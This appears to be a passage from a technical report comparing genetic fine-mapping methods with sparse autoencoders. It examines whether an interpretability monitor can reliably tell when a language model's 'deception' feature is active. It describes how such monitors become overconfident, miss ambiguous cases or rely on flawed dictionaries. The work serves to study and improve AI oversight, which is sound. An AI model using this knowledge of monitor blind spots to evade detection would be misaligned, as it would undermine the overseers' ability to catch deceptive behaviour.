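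## How inclusion probabilities have held up in genetics

Geneticists have long used sparse priors like the spike-and-slab to decide which of many neighbouring DNA variants affect a trait such as height. They don't know the true answer, but they can repeat an analysis with more people and check whether high inclusion probabilities stay high. The field therefore has evidence from real data about how far to trust an inclusion probability.

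### Fine-mapping

A genetic variant is a place in the DNA where people differ. People inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, so nearby variants are correlated, and a variant with no effect can be associated with a trait because it sits close to one that has an effect. Fine-mapping tries to pick out the causal variants, the ones that really do affect the trait. According to Li and Zhou (2025), in *Towards improved fine-mapping of candidate causal variants*, almost all the methods build on multiple regression, which considers the candidates jointly:

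y = Xb + noise

Here y lists the trait values of n people, each column of X records one variant across those people, and b holds the effects of the variants, most of them assumed to be zero. This is the sparse coding equation x = Df + noise with different letters:

| Fine-mapping | Sparse coding of activations |
|---|---|
| Trait values of n people | Activation vector with n entries |
| One variant across all n people | One feature direction |
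| Correlation between two variants | Overlap between two directions |
| Effect of a variant | Strength of a feature |
| Set of causal variants | Support |

Genetic variants are often strongly correlated with each other. *A simple new approach to variable selection in regression* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) used real DNA data in which the median variant was correlated above 0.9 with eight others. Some pairs are perfectly correlated, so no amount of data can separate them.

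### SuSiE and credible sets

Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with four variants. Variants 1 and 2 are identical in every person, and so are variants 3 and 4. One variant in each pair affects the trait. The posterior gives a probability of about 0.25 to each of the combinations {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}, so every variant has an inclusion probability of about 0.5. The inclusion probabilities would be the same if the posterior were split evenly between {1, 2} and {3, 4}, which would be a different conclusion about which variants affect the trait.

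A credible set provides the missing information. A 95% credible set is a group of variants with at least a 95% probability of containing a causal one. This example has two, {1, 2} and {3, 4}, which together indicate that one variant in each pair is causal.

The method that Wang and colleagues introduced, SuSiE (short for "sum of single effects"), produces such sets directly. Its building block is a regression in which exactly one variant has an effect. The probability that variant j is the one is then easy to compute:

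αⱼ = πⱼBⱼ / (π₁B₁ + π₂B₂ + …)

πⱼ is the prior probability of variant j, and Bⱼ measures how much better the data fit if j has an effect than if no variant does. SuSiE adds up several of these single effects:

1. Choose a maximum number of effects, L, and set them all to zero.
2. For one effect, subtract the current average estimates of the other effects from the trait values.
3. Use the formula to spread this effect's probability over all the variants, given what remains.
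4. Do the same for each effect in turn, and repeat the whole cycle until the results settle.
5. For each effect, collect the most probable variants until their probabilities add up to 95%.

A variant's inclusion probability is the chance that at least one of the L effects belongs to it, or 1 − (1 − α₁ⱼ)(1 − α₂ⱼ)…(1 − α_Lⱼ), where αₗⱼ is the probability that effect l belongs to variant j. SuSiE discards any credible set whose variants are only weakly correlated, because such a set usually means that L is larger than the number of effects the data support.

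SuSiE is a factorised approximation that assumes independence between effects rather than between variants, so it can represent "one of these two, but not both". Methods that factorise over variants often pick one of two identical variants and drop the other, as happened with "deception" and "fiction". SuSiE always gives identical variants the same probability if their priors are equal.

A credible set could be useful to a monitor. In the two-feature example with equal priors, "deception" and "fiction" each had an inclusion probability of 0.46, but the probability that at least one was active was 0.92. An alarm threshold of 0.9 on single features would miss this token. A reviewer might want to see it, along with a warning that the active feature could be "fiction", which is harmless.

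SuSiE's repeated cycles also matter because they can correct early mistakes. In one simulation by Wang and colleagues, two variants out of 1,000 had effects, but a third had the strongest association with the trait because it was correlated with both. After one cycle, SuSiE had a credible set that contained this third variant and neither of the causal ones. After ten cycles, it had two credible sets, each containing a causal variant, and the third variant was in neither. One of the sets had 37 members, so their individual probabilities were small even though the set was nearly certain to contain a causal variant. An SAE's encoder has no later cycles in which to correct a mistake like the one SuSiE made in its first cycle.

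### Calibration when the model fits

Wang and colleagues tested SuSiE on 6,000 artificial data sets. They took real DNA data from 574 people, chose between one and five causal variants at random, drew the effects from a normal distribution and added normal noise. These are very nearly the assumptions of the model. The inclusion probabilities from SuSiE and three rival programs were all reasonably well calibrated. The 95% credible sets did as follows:

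| Causal variants | Sets containing a causal variant | Causal variants found in some set | Median set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 99% | 3 |
| 2 | 95% | 67% | 4 |
| 3 | 93% | 52% | 6 |
| 4 | 92% | 45% | 6 |
| 5 | 90% | 37% | 7 |

With more causal variants, the sets became less reliable and missed more of the variants. Some of these misses occurred because the simulations fixed how much of the trait the variants explained in total, so each effect was weaker when there were more of them. The trend is still a concern for activation vectors, which often have dozens of active features.

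Calibration on average can also hide errors in particular cases. *Improving the coverage of credible sets in Bayesian genetic fine-mapping* simulated studies with one causal variant and an effect size drawn from the model's prior. It then held each effect fixed and repeated the study 5,000 times, and the accuracy of the claimed coverage still varied between effects. Bayesian probabilities are guaranteed to be right only on average over the prior, so they may be too high for weak effects and too low for strong ones, or the reverse.

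### Replication in a larger sample

Real traits have no known list of causal variants to check the inclusion probabilities against. In *Improving fine-mapping by modeling infinitesimal effects*, Cui, Elzur and colleagues (2024) instead tested the probabilities by running the same analysis on random subsamples of 100,000 people and on the full sample of 366,194, then comparing the results. The data came from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and covered ten traits, including height, bone density and LDL cholesterol.

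Their measure, the replication failure rate, is the share of variants with inclusion probabilities above 0.9 in the subsample that drop below 0.1 in the full sample. They tested SuSiE and FINEMAP, a program that searches for combinations of variants that fit well.

| Method | Errors implied by the stated probabilities | Replication failures |
|---|---|---|
| SuSiE | 1.8% | 15% |
| FINEMAP | 2.0% | 12% |

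The failure rates were about eight and six times the stated error rates. If causal variants are sparse, and the full sample is large enough to detect the ones found in the subsample, the failure rate is roughly a lower bound on the share of false findings. A variant whose inclusion probability fell from 0.95 to 0.5 would not count as a failure.

A variant that fails to replicate may still have an effect, because the full-sample probability could be the wrong one. Cui and colleagues therefore looked at what the variants do. Those that failed to replicate were less likely than those that replicated to alter a protein or lie in a stretch of DNA that may regulate genes, which suggests that many were false findings. But they were still more likely to do so than variants in general, so some were probably real causes that got too low a probability in the larger analysis.

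In simulations where the model was correct, the failure rate closely matched the stated error rate. The approximations inside SuSiE and FINEMAP are therefore unlikely to explain the gap, and the model they share is the more plausible cause.

In an earlier preprint under the same title, Cui, Elzur and colleagues (2022) ran further checks on height. Ten new subsamples produced failures in 88 regions of the genome, and only 19 of those regions failed more than twice, so the failures did not come from just a few unusual regions. They also tried to screen out the failures using seven properties, such as how common a variant is, how strongly it is associated with height, and the inclusion probability itself. No simple cutoff on any of these properties removed the failures without also discarding many good findings.

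### The small effects that a sparse model leaves out

To find the cause, Cui and colleagues simulated traits using the DNA of 149,630 people and violated the model's assumptions in several ways. Adding many very small effects disrupted the calibration, but errors in the DNA data and non-normal effect sizes did not.

In these simulations, 1% of all variants had a small effect, typically about a hundredth the size of the large effects. When the small effects accounted for 75% of the genetic contribution to the trait, only about 80% of the variants with an inclusion probability of at least 0.9 were causal, even counting those with tiny effects. Their stated probabilities implied about 97%.

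A sparse model can explain the data only as a few large effects plus noise that is independent from person to person. Thousands of small effects fit neither category. Because neighbouring variants are correlated, their small effects add up to a pattern shared by people with similar DNA, and some non-causal variant will happen to match it. The model can't treat this shared pattern as independent noise, so it gives that variant a high inclusion probability. In the simulations, the false findings were more strongly correlated with the combined small effects than the true findings were.

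More data makes this worse. Random noise averages out as the sample grows, but the pattern from the small effects stays, so the model gives more probability to the wrong answer. The preprint's results for height fit this account. SuSiE's failure rate was 20% with the original sample sizes and about 9%, give or take 5 points, when Cui and colleagues reduced both samples.

### How much the corrected models helped

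SuSiE-inf and FINEMAP-inf, the corrected versions from Cui and colleagues, give every variant a small random effect in addition to the few large ones:

y = X(b + a) + noise, with each aⱼ drawn from Normal(0, τ²)

Averaging over the small effects changes the covariance of the unexplained part from σ²I to σ²I + τ²XXᵀ. The model therefore assigns more variance to the directions that many variants share, so identifying a causal variant there takes stronger evidence. The model estimates τ² separately for each region.

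The correction improved calibration in the simulations with small effects and substantially reduced SuSiE's replication failure rate on the real traits, though the rate remained higher than in simulations where the model was correct. Variants that only SuSiE-inf rated above 0.9 were 58% more likely to belong to the functional categories than variants that only SuSiE rated that high. The equivalent difference for FINEMAP was 38%, which could have been chance.

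With the correction, the number of variants with inclusion probabilities above 0.9 fell modestly, by 16%, from 1,876 to 1,578, while the number that replicated fell by 11%. But the correction only deals with the kind of omission it models. When Cui and colleagues simulated differences in ancestry that affected the trait, and analysed the data with a basic method that didn't adjust for them, SuSiE-inf was more overconfident than SuSiE.

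In *Genome-wide fine-mapping improves identification of causal variants* (2026), Wu, Zheng and colleagues again found SuSiE and FINEMAP overconfident at high probabilities. The corrected versions did reasonably well when causal variants were scattered at random, but not when they were concentrated among common variants with many correlated neighbours. SBayesRC, which analyses the whole genome at once, stayed close to calibrated in both cases. It uses several slabs of different widths and estimates from the data which kinds of variants are more likely to have effects. On three real traits, its high-probability variants replicated in a separate sample of 100,000 people 8% more often than those of SuSiE-inf and 31% more often than those of FINEMAP.

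### From measured variants to learned features

SAEs don't reconstruct activation vectors perfectly, and the part they miss corresponds to the small effects that a sparse genetic model omits. The problem could be more serious in language models. In genetics, much of the noise comes from sources other than genes, such as differences in diet or measurement error. A language model computes its activation vectors exactly, so the noise term in the sparse coding equation consists almost entirely of structure that the dictionary leaves out.

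The missed part of the vector could make a monitor overconfident. Suppose "deception" has a prior of 0.01 and a strength of 1 when active, no other feature overlaps with it, and its dot product with the vector is 1.3. With a noise variance of 0.1, its inclusion probability is 0.97. If the missed part adds 0.1 to the variance along the feature's direction, the correct probability is 0.36. Estimating σ² from the data wouldn't necessarily help, because the model assumes the same variance in all directions, and the missed part may be concentrated in a few.

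The remedy from genetics could be applied to language models by giving the unexplained part a covariance that differs between directions. The developer of an SAE would have more data for estimating this covariance than a geneticist, who has to estimate τ² from one trait in one region, because the developer can collect reconstruction errors from millions of tokens. A normal distribution would still describe the unexplained part poorly if whole features were missing from the dictionary, since those features would be zero on most tokens and large on a few.

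The greatest difference is that geneticists measure X, while an SAE has to learn D. Genetics still gives some idea of how much damage a wrong dictionary can do, because researchers without individual records often borrow the correlations between variants from another group of people. In an example from the Stephens Lab guide to the SuSiE software, correlations from a panel of about 500 people led to 29 credible sets in one region. Allowing for the panel's small size cut this to three, and allowing for a mismatch between the two groups left one. Nobody knows the true number for that region, but most of the 29 sets depended on treating the borrowed correlations as exact.

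Gaps in X can also make the stated probabilities too high. *FINEMAP-miss* simulated pooled analyses in which some studies lacked data on some variants. At most levels of stated probability, the share of variants that were causal was far below the figure FINEMAP gave, unless the researchers first filled in the missing results. A learned dictionary can have both faults, with directions that are slightly wrong and features that are missing.

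Another difference is that the UK Biobank analyses had many more measurements than candidates, with 366,194 people and roughly 10,000 to 25,000 variants per region. An SAE has more candidates than measurements, so more combinations of features fit about equally well. Time is also a constraint. SuSiE took an average of 0.64 seconds on simulated data sets with 1,000 variants, three of them causal. At that speed, running it on each token of a 200-token answer would take about two minutes, even with a dictionary of only 1,000 features, though a version written for graphics processors could be much faster.

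The replication test would be fairly easy to adapt. The people in a genetic study correspond to the entries of an activation vector, so a developer could hide a random share of the entries, compute the inclusion probabilities, and then recompute them with all the entries. The developer would count how many features fall from above 0.9 to below 0.1. A high count would reveal overconfidence, even if no one knows which features were truly active. A low count would be less informative, because a wrong dictionary can lead to the same wrong answer both times.

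## The gap between a fast encoder and full sparse inference

SuSiE corrected its early mistake by making ten passes over the same data. An SAE's encoder makes only one pass over each activation vector, and the resulting loss of accuracy is called the amortisation gap. If this gap caused most of an SAE's errors, a slower inference method could remove them without changing the dictionary, but no inference method could remove errors caused by the dictionary itself.

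### Slow inference, one round at a time

For a fixed dictionary D, sparse coding looks for the strengths f that minimise the squared error plus the penalty, ‖x − Df‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …). The classic algorithm for this is ISTA (the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm). It starts with every strength at zero and repeats four steps:

1. Rebuild the vector from the current strengths and subtract the result from x.
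2. Take the dot product of the remainder with every feature direction.
3. Raise each strength by its dot product times a step size s.
4. Lower each strength by sλ/2, and set it to zero if that makes it negative.

In one line, f ← max(0, f + s Dᵀ(x − Df) − sλ/2). This is the version for strengths that can't be negative.

The earlier example, with directions (1, 0) for "deception" and (0.8, 0.6) for "fiction", shows what the repetition achieves. Suppose λ = 0.2, s = 0.5, and the vector is (0.8, 0.6), which is exactly the "fiction" direction.

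| Round | Deception | Fiction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| 21 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Final | 0 | 0.90 |

After one round both features are on, because the vector overlaps with both directions. As "fiction" grows, it accounts for more of the vector and leaves less for "deception" to explain, until "deception" switches off in round 21. (The final strength is 0.90 and not 1 because the penalty shrinks it.)

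FISTA speeds up ISTA by pushing the strengths a little further in the direction of their last change before each round. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual number of rounds as 100 to 300. Each round multiplies by the dictionary twice, once to rebuild the vector and once to score the remainder, whereas an encoder multiplies by a matrix of that size once. Two hundred rounds therefore take about as much computation as 400 encoder passes. LISTA, a version of ISTA that learns separate settings for each round, needs only 10 to 20 rounds.

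### The gap for a single best answer

When the goal is one set of strengths, the amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's output and the best sparse code for the same vector and dictionary. We can measure it by calculating the quantity that sparse coding minimises for each and subtracting. In the example, that quantity is 0.277 after one round and 0.190 at the end, so an encoder that stopped after one round would have a gap of 0.087.

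A small gap doesn't guarantee that the right features are active. After ten rounds the gap is only 0.011, but "deception" is still active at 0.12. A monitor that checks whether a feature is above zero would raise a false alarm.

Closing this gap completely would still not give the probability that a feature is active. Mencattini and colleagues describe SAE training as amortised maximum a posteriori inference, which means the encoder learns to return the single most probable code. Running FISTA to convergence returns that code exactly. For the earlier vector (0.9, 0.3), the code is the same whether the base rates make the probability of "deception" 0.07 or 0.46.

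### The gap for a probability distribution

An encoder can instead output a distribution over the features, such as one inclusion probability for each. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, defined the gap for this case. Let Q be the encoder's distribution over the switches h, and let L(Q) be the average of log(p(x, h)/Q(h)) under Q. This average is never higher than log p(x), the log-probability that the model gives to the vector, so it has the name "evidence lower bound". The shortfall equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q and the true posterior, and it has two parts:

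log p(x) − L(Q) = [log p(x) − L(Q\*)] + [L(Q\*) − L(Q)]

Q\* is the best distribution in the chosen family for this vector. The first bracket is the approximation gap, which remains even after unlimited computation because the family is too simple. The second is the amortisation gap, which comes from using one learned function for all vectors.

Reducing the amortisation gap can make inclusion probabilities less accurate. In the two-feature example with equal priors, the factorised distribution with the lowest divergence was confident and wrong. An encoder that output the correct probability for each feature would therefore have an amortisation gap, and training it to close that gap would make its probabilities wrong.

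To measure both gaps, Cremer and colleagues trained variational autoencoders on images. These networks have an encoder that outputs a distribution over hidden variables. For up to 1,000 images per data set, they fitted a separate distribution to each image to find Q\*, and they estimated log p(x) by intensive sampling. With the simplest family, in which every hidden variable is independent and normal, the average gaps in log-probability were:

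| Images | Approximation gap | Amortisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Simplified photographs (CIFAR-10) | 14.75 | 37.47 |

The encoders in the table had several layers. In another test on the digits, Cremer and colleagues kept a trained decoder fixed and gave it a new encoder with no hidden layers, which is closer to an SAE's. The approximation gap was 1.91 and the amortisation gap was 43.22. An SAE's decoder is linear and should be easier to invert than theirs, so the amortisation gap for an SAE may be a different size.

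They also found that training adapts the model to its encoder. When they trained on digits with the simple family, the true posterior ended up close to that family, with the gap of 1.43 shown in the table. When they trained with a more flexible family, the gap between the true posterior and the best simple distribution was 24.6. So a small approximation gap could mean that the simple family suits the data, or only that training has made the model's posteriors fit the simple family.

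No encoder can do better than fitting each vector separately, because a separate fit could always choose the encoder's output. An encoder gives identical inputs identical outputs, so it can match separate fits only if identical inputs also have identical best answers. In *Amortized Variational Inference*, Margossian and Blei (2023) proved that, in general, this holds only for models in which each data point has its own hidden variables and these depend only on settings shared by all data points.

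S3C, the spike-and-slab model for images, meets this condition because it treats tokens as independent. A model in which features persist from token to token fails it, because earlier tokens can change the probability that a feature is active given the same current vector. An encoder that reads only that vector must give the same answer in every context. In some models, letting the encoder also read the previous vector closes the gap. But Margossian and Blei show that in a hidden Markov model, where each hidden state depends on the one before it, the gap remains even with such extra inputs.

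### Why one pass must fail on some vectors

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that an ordinary SAE encoder has a gap even where perfect recovery is possible. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- There are N features, and the activation vector has M entries, with M smaller than N.
- Up to k features can be active at once, in any combination, where k is at least 2.
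- The vector is an exact sum of the active directions, without noise.
- M is at least k × log(N/k), and the dictionary has the restricted isometry property: any sparse combination of its directions keeps roughly its original length.

Under the last assumption, two different sparse codes can't give the same vector, because their difference would be a sparse combination with length zero, which the assumption rules out. Results from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, then guarantee that a slow method can find the right code.

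The proof that a single pass can't do so goes by contradiction. Suppose an encoder recovers every allowed code.

1. Activate each feature alone at strength 1, and write down all N scores that the encoder computes. This gives a table with N rows and N columns.
2. For ReLU to return the right answer, the active feature's score must be 1, and all other scores must be zero or negative.
3. Now activate features 1 and 2 together. The scores add up, because the encoder is linear until it applies the activation rule. Feature 1's score is therefore 1 plus the contribution from feature 2. The right answer is still 1, so the contribution is exactly zero.
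4. The same holds for every pair, so the table has ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. None of its N rows is a combination of the others.
5. But the encoder computes every score from the same M numbers, so at most M rows can be independent. Since M is smaller than N, this is impossible.

The same reasoning applies to TopK and JumpReLU, because they also pass the scores they keep through unchanged.

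The theorem concerns exact strengths, while a monitor may only need to know which features are on. A fast encoder can get this wrong too, as the three features in a plane with directions 120 degrees apart show. If at most two features are active, feature A is on for every vector within 120 degrees of its direction, a region 240 degrees wide. A linear score with a threshold can't match this region because it marks out one side of a straight line, which is at most 180 degrees. For example, suppose the encoder scores each feature by its dot product, and A has strength 1 while B has strength 0.3. B's score is then 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so B appears to be off, whereas sparse coding with a small penalty finds both features.

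In an appendix, O'Neill and colleagues say that the result is a worst-case one, which shows that some codes fail but not how many fail or how large the errors are. Earlier work had shown that a one-layer encoder whose weights start close to the true dictionary can find the right support for most randomly drawn codes. The proof also does not cover encoders with more layers or iterative methods.

### Tests with known codes

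To measure the gap in practice, O'Neill and colleagues generated vectors from known features. Most of their tests used vectors with 8 entries, each combining 3 active features out of a possible 16. The theorem's lower limit for that case is about 5 entries, so the problem was solvable. They scored each method by pairing its features with the true ones and averaging the correlations between their strengths. This average is called the mean correlation coefficient, and a perfect score is 1.

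They separated the two jobs of an SAE by supplying one part of the answer at a time:

- With the true codes as training targets, an encoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE's encoder.
- With the true dictionary fixed, an encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE's, and optimising the strengths separately for each vector scored highest of all.
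- With neither supplied, sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the other methods. Optimising each vector's strengths with the SAE's own dictionary did about as well as using the SAE's encoder.

The slow method's advantage over the SAE's encoder thus disappeared when it had to use the dictionary that the SAE had learned.

A larger test used 500,000 examples, with 1,000 features, 200 entries and 20 active features. The encoders with a hidden layer beat the SAE by slightly more than before. This test supplied the true codes and didn't include sparse coding, so it confirms that a one-layer encoder is limited at that size but doesn't show how well sparse coding would have done.

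The original tests also made every feature equally common, which is unrealistic for language. When O'Neill and colleagues made some features much more frequent than others, scores with neither part supplied fell from 0.7–0.8 to 0.5–0.6. Sparse coding still led, but by a smaller margin.

### The comparison on GPT-2

Sparse coding did not keep its lead on a real language model. O'Neill and colleagues trained three methods on GPT-2 Small activation vectors from 406 million tokens, using dictionaries of 16,896 features. The sparse coding method was a locally competitive algorithm, which adjusted the feature strengths over 100 rounds. To measure interpretability, GPT-4o described 500 features from each method, and a second copy used the descriptions to predict which examples would activate each feature.

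| Method | Reconstruction error | L0 | Inactive features | Median F1 of the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| Encoder with a hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Sparse coding | 0.070 | 18.6 | 0% | about 0.6 |

Sparse coding had the largest reconstruction error and was no more interpretable than the SAE. O'Neill and colleagues say they hadn't optimised it for this scale and think poor training probably explains the result. Sparse coding also used about half as many features per token, which would raise the error by itself. That count is uncertain because no feature's strength reached exactly zero and they ignored strengths below 0.00001.

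The encoder with a hidden layer did best, but this result is weak evidence of its accuracy when activations are near zero, because the descriptions came from the ten tokens on which each feature was strongest. A monitor's hard cases are tokens on which a feature is weak or ambiguous.

### New combinations of concepts

Barin-Pacela and colleagues, including David Klindt, who also worked on the theorem, argue that the dictionary is a bigger problem than the encoder. They tested combinations of concepts that had not appeared together in training. In their artificial data, each active concept has a strength between 0 and 1. Concept 1 appears only alongside concepts from the first half of the list during training, and only alongside concepts from the second half in the test. The task is to decide whether concept 1's strength is above 0.5.

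A monitor would face a shift like this if all its training examples of deception were about money and it then had to detect a lie about medicine. A classifier can do well in training by tracking concepts that accompany the target, but this shortcut fails when the target appears with different concepts.

The smallest version has three concepts and two-dimensional vectors. Concepts 1 and 2 occur together in training, as do 2 and 3, but 1 and 3 occur together only in the test. An SAE with an extra encoder layer recovered the training combinations almost perfectly. It was completely wrong on the new pair because it assigned the vectors to combinations it had already seen. The extra layer had closed the amortisation gap only for familiar combinations.

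Larger versions had between 50 and 10,000 concepts, with 10 active at a time. FISTA with the true dictionary was correct about 97% of the time on new combinations, regardless of the number of concepts. So the vectors contained enough information, and slow inference could extract it.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues then kept each trained SAE's dictionary and compared three ways of estimating the strengths: the SAE's own encoder, FISTA starting from zero, and FISTA starting from the encoder's output. All three had mean correlations of roughly 0.15 to 0.4. DL-FISTA, which learns its own dictionary by alternating FISTA with updates to the directions, reached 0.75 to 0.95 where it succeeded. Running FISTA with the SAE's dictionary didn't close the gap because the dictionary's directions were wrong.

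At 5,000 concepts, the average cosine similarity between the learned and true directions was only about 0.2 to 0.35, where 1 is a perfect match. A ReLU SAE switched on about 120 features per vector, but only about one of them (0.9%) was among the ten that were really active. A TopK SAE switched on ten, of which 3% were correct.

### When the encoder still matters

TopK was an exception with smaller dictionaries. At 100 concepts, its directions had an average similarity of 0.93 to the true ones, but only 49% of the features it switched on were correct.

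FISTA with that TopK dictionary reached a mean correlation of about 0.87 on new combinations. In a separate experiment with the same number of concepts, the TopK SAE itself levelled off between 0.35 and 0.45, even on familiar combinations. If the two experiments are comparable, the encoder caused a large loss in correlation.

Other results from Barin-Pacela and colleagues support the same conclusion. The slow methods' scores depended on the penalty λ, and with a better λ at 5,000 concepts, FISTA raised the correlation from 0.25 to about 0.4 for some SAEs. An appendix reports consistent gains from replacing the encoder, especially on new combinations, although the main text reports no meaningful improvement. The evidence suggests that better inference gains little until the dictionary is good, at which point the encoder becomes the main source of error.

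Learning a good dictionary is hard for slow methods too. DL-FISTA's mean correlation fell to about 0.3 at 10,000 concepts, and at 5,000 its directions were no better than the SAEs'. At 100 concepts, its correlation rose from 0.5 with 100 training examples to 0.98 with 1,000, but more data hardly helped the SAEs.

Dense probes were not a safe alternative in these tests. With up to 500 concepts, they were right about 83% of the time on new combinations, compared with 92% for a classifier using DL-FISTA's codes, though DL-FISTA fell behind the probes with larger dictionaries. Barin-Pacela and colleagues explain the probes' lower accuracy by arguing that reading concepts out linearly requires longer vectors than sparse coding does. For a million concepts with 100 active, ignoring constant factors, sparse coding needs vectors with about 920 entries, while linear readout needs about 20,000. A typical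 language model's vectors have around 4,000 entries.

### Results on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also compared the methods on activation vectors from two real models, Pythia-70M from the research group EleutherAI and Gemma-2-2B from Google. The dictionaries had 2,048 and 16,384 features. For each of eight text-classification tasks, they trained a classifier on each method's feature strengths and, for comparison, a dense probe. The average accuracies over three training runs were:

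| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| DL-FISTA | 92.38% | 95.79% |
| SAE | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| Dense probe | 92.21% | 95.62% |

On Gemma, DL-FISTA beat the TopK SAE on all eight tasks, by 0.31 to 2.24 percentage points, and beat the dense probe on six. On Pythia, it led by 0.17 points, which is about as large as the statistical uncertainty.

These results show that slow inference is feasible with a dictionary of 16,384 features. The experiments didn't test new combinations of concepts, because no public benchmark of natural text holds out known combinations. DL-FISTA replaced both the encoder and the dictionary, so their effects can't be separated. A classifier that weighs thousands of feature strengths can reach 95% even if no single feature matches a real concept, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a monitor that depends on one feature would work.

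### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

We don't know the true dictionary of a language model, so we can't measure how wrong a learned one is. But we can train the same SAE several times to see how much of the learned dictionary depends on chance. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on the same GPT-2 vectors in the same order, varying only the random starting values.

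They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if some direction there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. This is a generous standard, because it allows two directions to differ by about 45 degrees. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The shares depended on the type of SAE:

| SAE type | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
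|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Longer training helped only up to a point. The unstable share of the TopK features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Unstable features were active on fewer tokens than stable ones (0.18% against 0.44%), and removing them harmed the rebuilt vectors and GPT-2's predictions less. Automatic descriptions of them mostly mentioned surface patterns, such as words beginning with certain letters. These findings are mildly reassuring for a monitor of deception, though safety features are also rare and could be unstable too.

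Each run found different unstable features, but together their directions covered much the same region of the activation space, so they were not random noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 80 features had independent directions and 20 shared a single plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. An SAE can find the plane without finding the individual features in it. When this happens, a probability for the whole group, as with a credible set in genetics, would be more reproducible than one for any single feature.

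A stable feature can still be wrong. ReLU SAEs had the most stable dictionaries on GPT-2, but in the artificial tests of Barin-Pacela and colleagues, their directions were further from the true ones than TopK's. All runs use the same training objective, so they can share the errors it causes. Absorption, for example, lowers the training penalty whatever the seed.

A stability check can still detect failures that labels don't reveal. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing about language, the share of stable features collapsed. Some features still received descriptions that scored well on the automatic test.

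### Exact inference with a wrong dictionary

Inclusion probabilities are computed assuming the dictionary is correct, so any error in the dictionary carries over to them. Suppose an SAE has learned a single direction for both "deception" and "fiction", halfway between the two. Its cosine similarity with the true deception direction is 0.95, which would count as an excellent match in any of the tests above. People label the feature "deception" because the examples they looked at were lies told in stories.

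For the pure fiction vector (0.8, 0.6), the merged feature has an inclusion probability of 0.92, while the correct dictionary gives deception a probability of 0.01. Both figures use the earlier settings of noise variance 0.1, strength 1 for active features, and base rates of 0.01 for deception and 0.1 for fiction. The merged feature is on whenever either concept is present, so its base rate is 0.109.

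The 0.92 contains no inference error. The dictionary has a single feature, so the calculation covers both possible supports exactly, and a longer run of FISTA or a sampler couldn't improve on it. The result is also close to 0.94, the probability that at least one of the two concepts is present. Only a test with labels for deception itself would reveal the error, because a calibration test that counted the merged feature as the truth would find little wrong.

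A fuller Bayesian treatment would also put a probability on each possible dictionary and average over them. A developer could approximate this by training SAEs from different seeds and computing the probability of "deception" with each one. If the answers ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the dictionary would be a major source of doubt. Close agreement would be weaker evidence that the dictionary is reliable, because every run might have merged the same two concepts. The comparison also works only for features that have a counterpart in the other runs, and about one in ten of the TopK features on GPT-2 almost never had one.

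## Probabilistic sparse autoencoders trained on language models

Since 2025, several groups have built probabilities into SAEs trained on language-model activations. To be useful to a monitor, such a model would need to output the probability that each feature is active, and someone would need to check that these probabilities are calibrated.

### The variational SAE

Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, combined a TopK SAE with a variational autoencoder. For each token, their model works as follows:

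1. The encoder outputs a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ for every feature.
2. It draws a random score zᵢ = μᵢ + σᵢεᵢ, where εᵢ is standard normal noise.
3. TopK keeps the k scores that are furthest from zero and sets the rest to zero.
4. The decoder rebuilds the activation vector from the scores that remain.

Apart from a small term that revives unused features, training minimises:

‖x − x̂‖² + β Σ ½(μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − log σᵢ²)

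The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the encoder's distributions and standard normal ones, and β sets its weight.

Baker and Li hoped that noise would limit how much information each feature could carry, which might push the dictionary towards broader concepts. They weren't looking for calibrated probabilities. Their encoder doesn't output the probability that a feature is active, because a normal distribution, like a Laplace distribution, assigns zero probability to a value of exactly zero. Zeros appear only when TopK discards a score.

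An early version, described in a blog post by Baker, Li and colleagues (2025), fixed every σᵢ at 1. It rebuilt activation vectors less accurately than a TopK SAE, and many of its features never became active. Baker and Li later showed that fixing the variance removes the probabilistic part of the model. The released code doesn't draw samples in that case, and the KL term reduces to half the sum of the squared means. The model is then a TopK SAE with an L2 penalty on its scores.

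To confirm this, Baker and Li trained both models 13 times with different random seeds. The two differed at first, but only because of five implementation details, such as the scale of the decoder's initial weights. Once all five matched, the models differed by 0.0003 in explained variance, the share of the variance in the activation vectors that the rebuilt vectors reproduce.

An L2 penalty doesn't encourage broad concepts either, because it favours spreading one concept over several features. The penalty on a component of size c is proportional to c² if one feature carries it, but to c²/2 if two features with the same direction each carry half.

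### Noise before the cutoff

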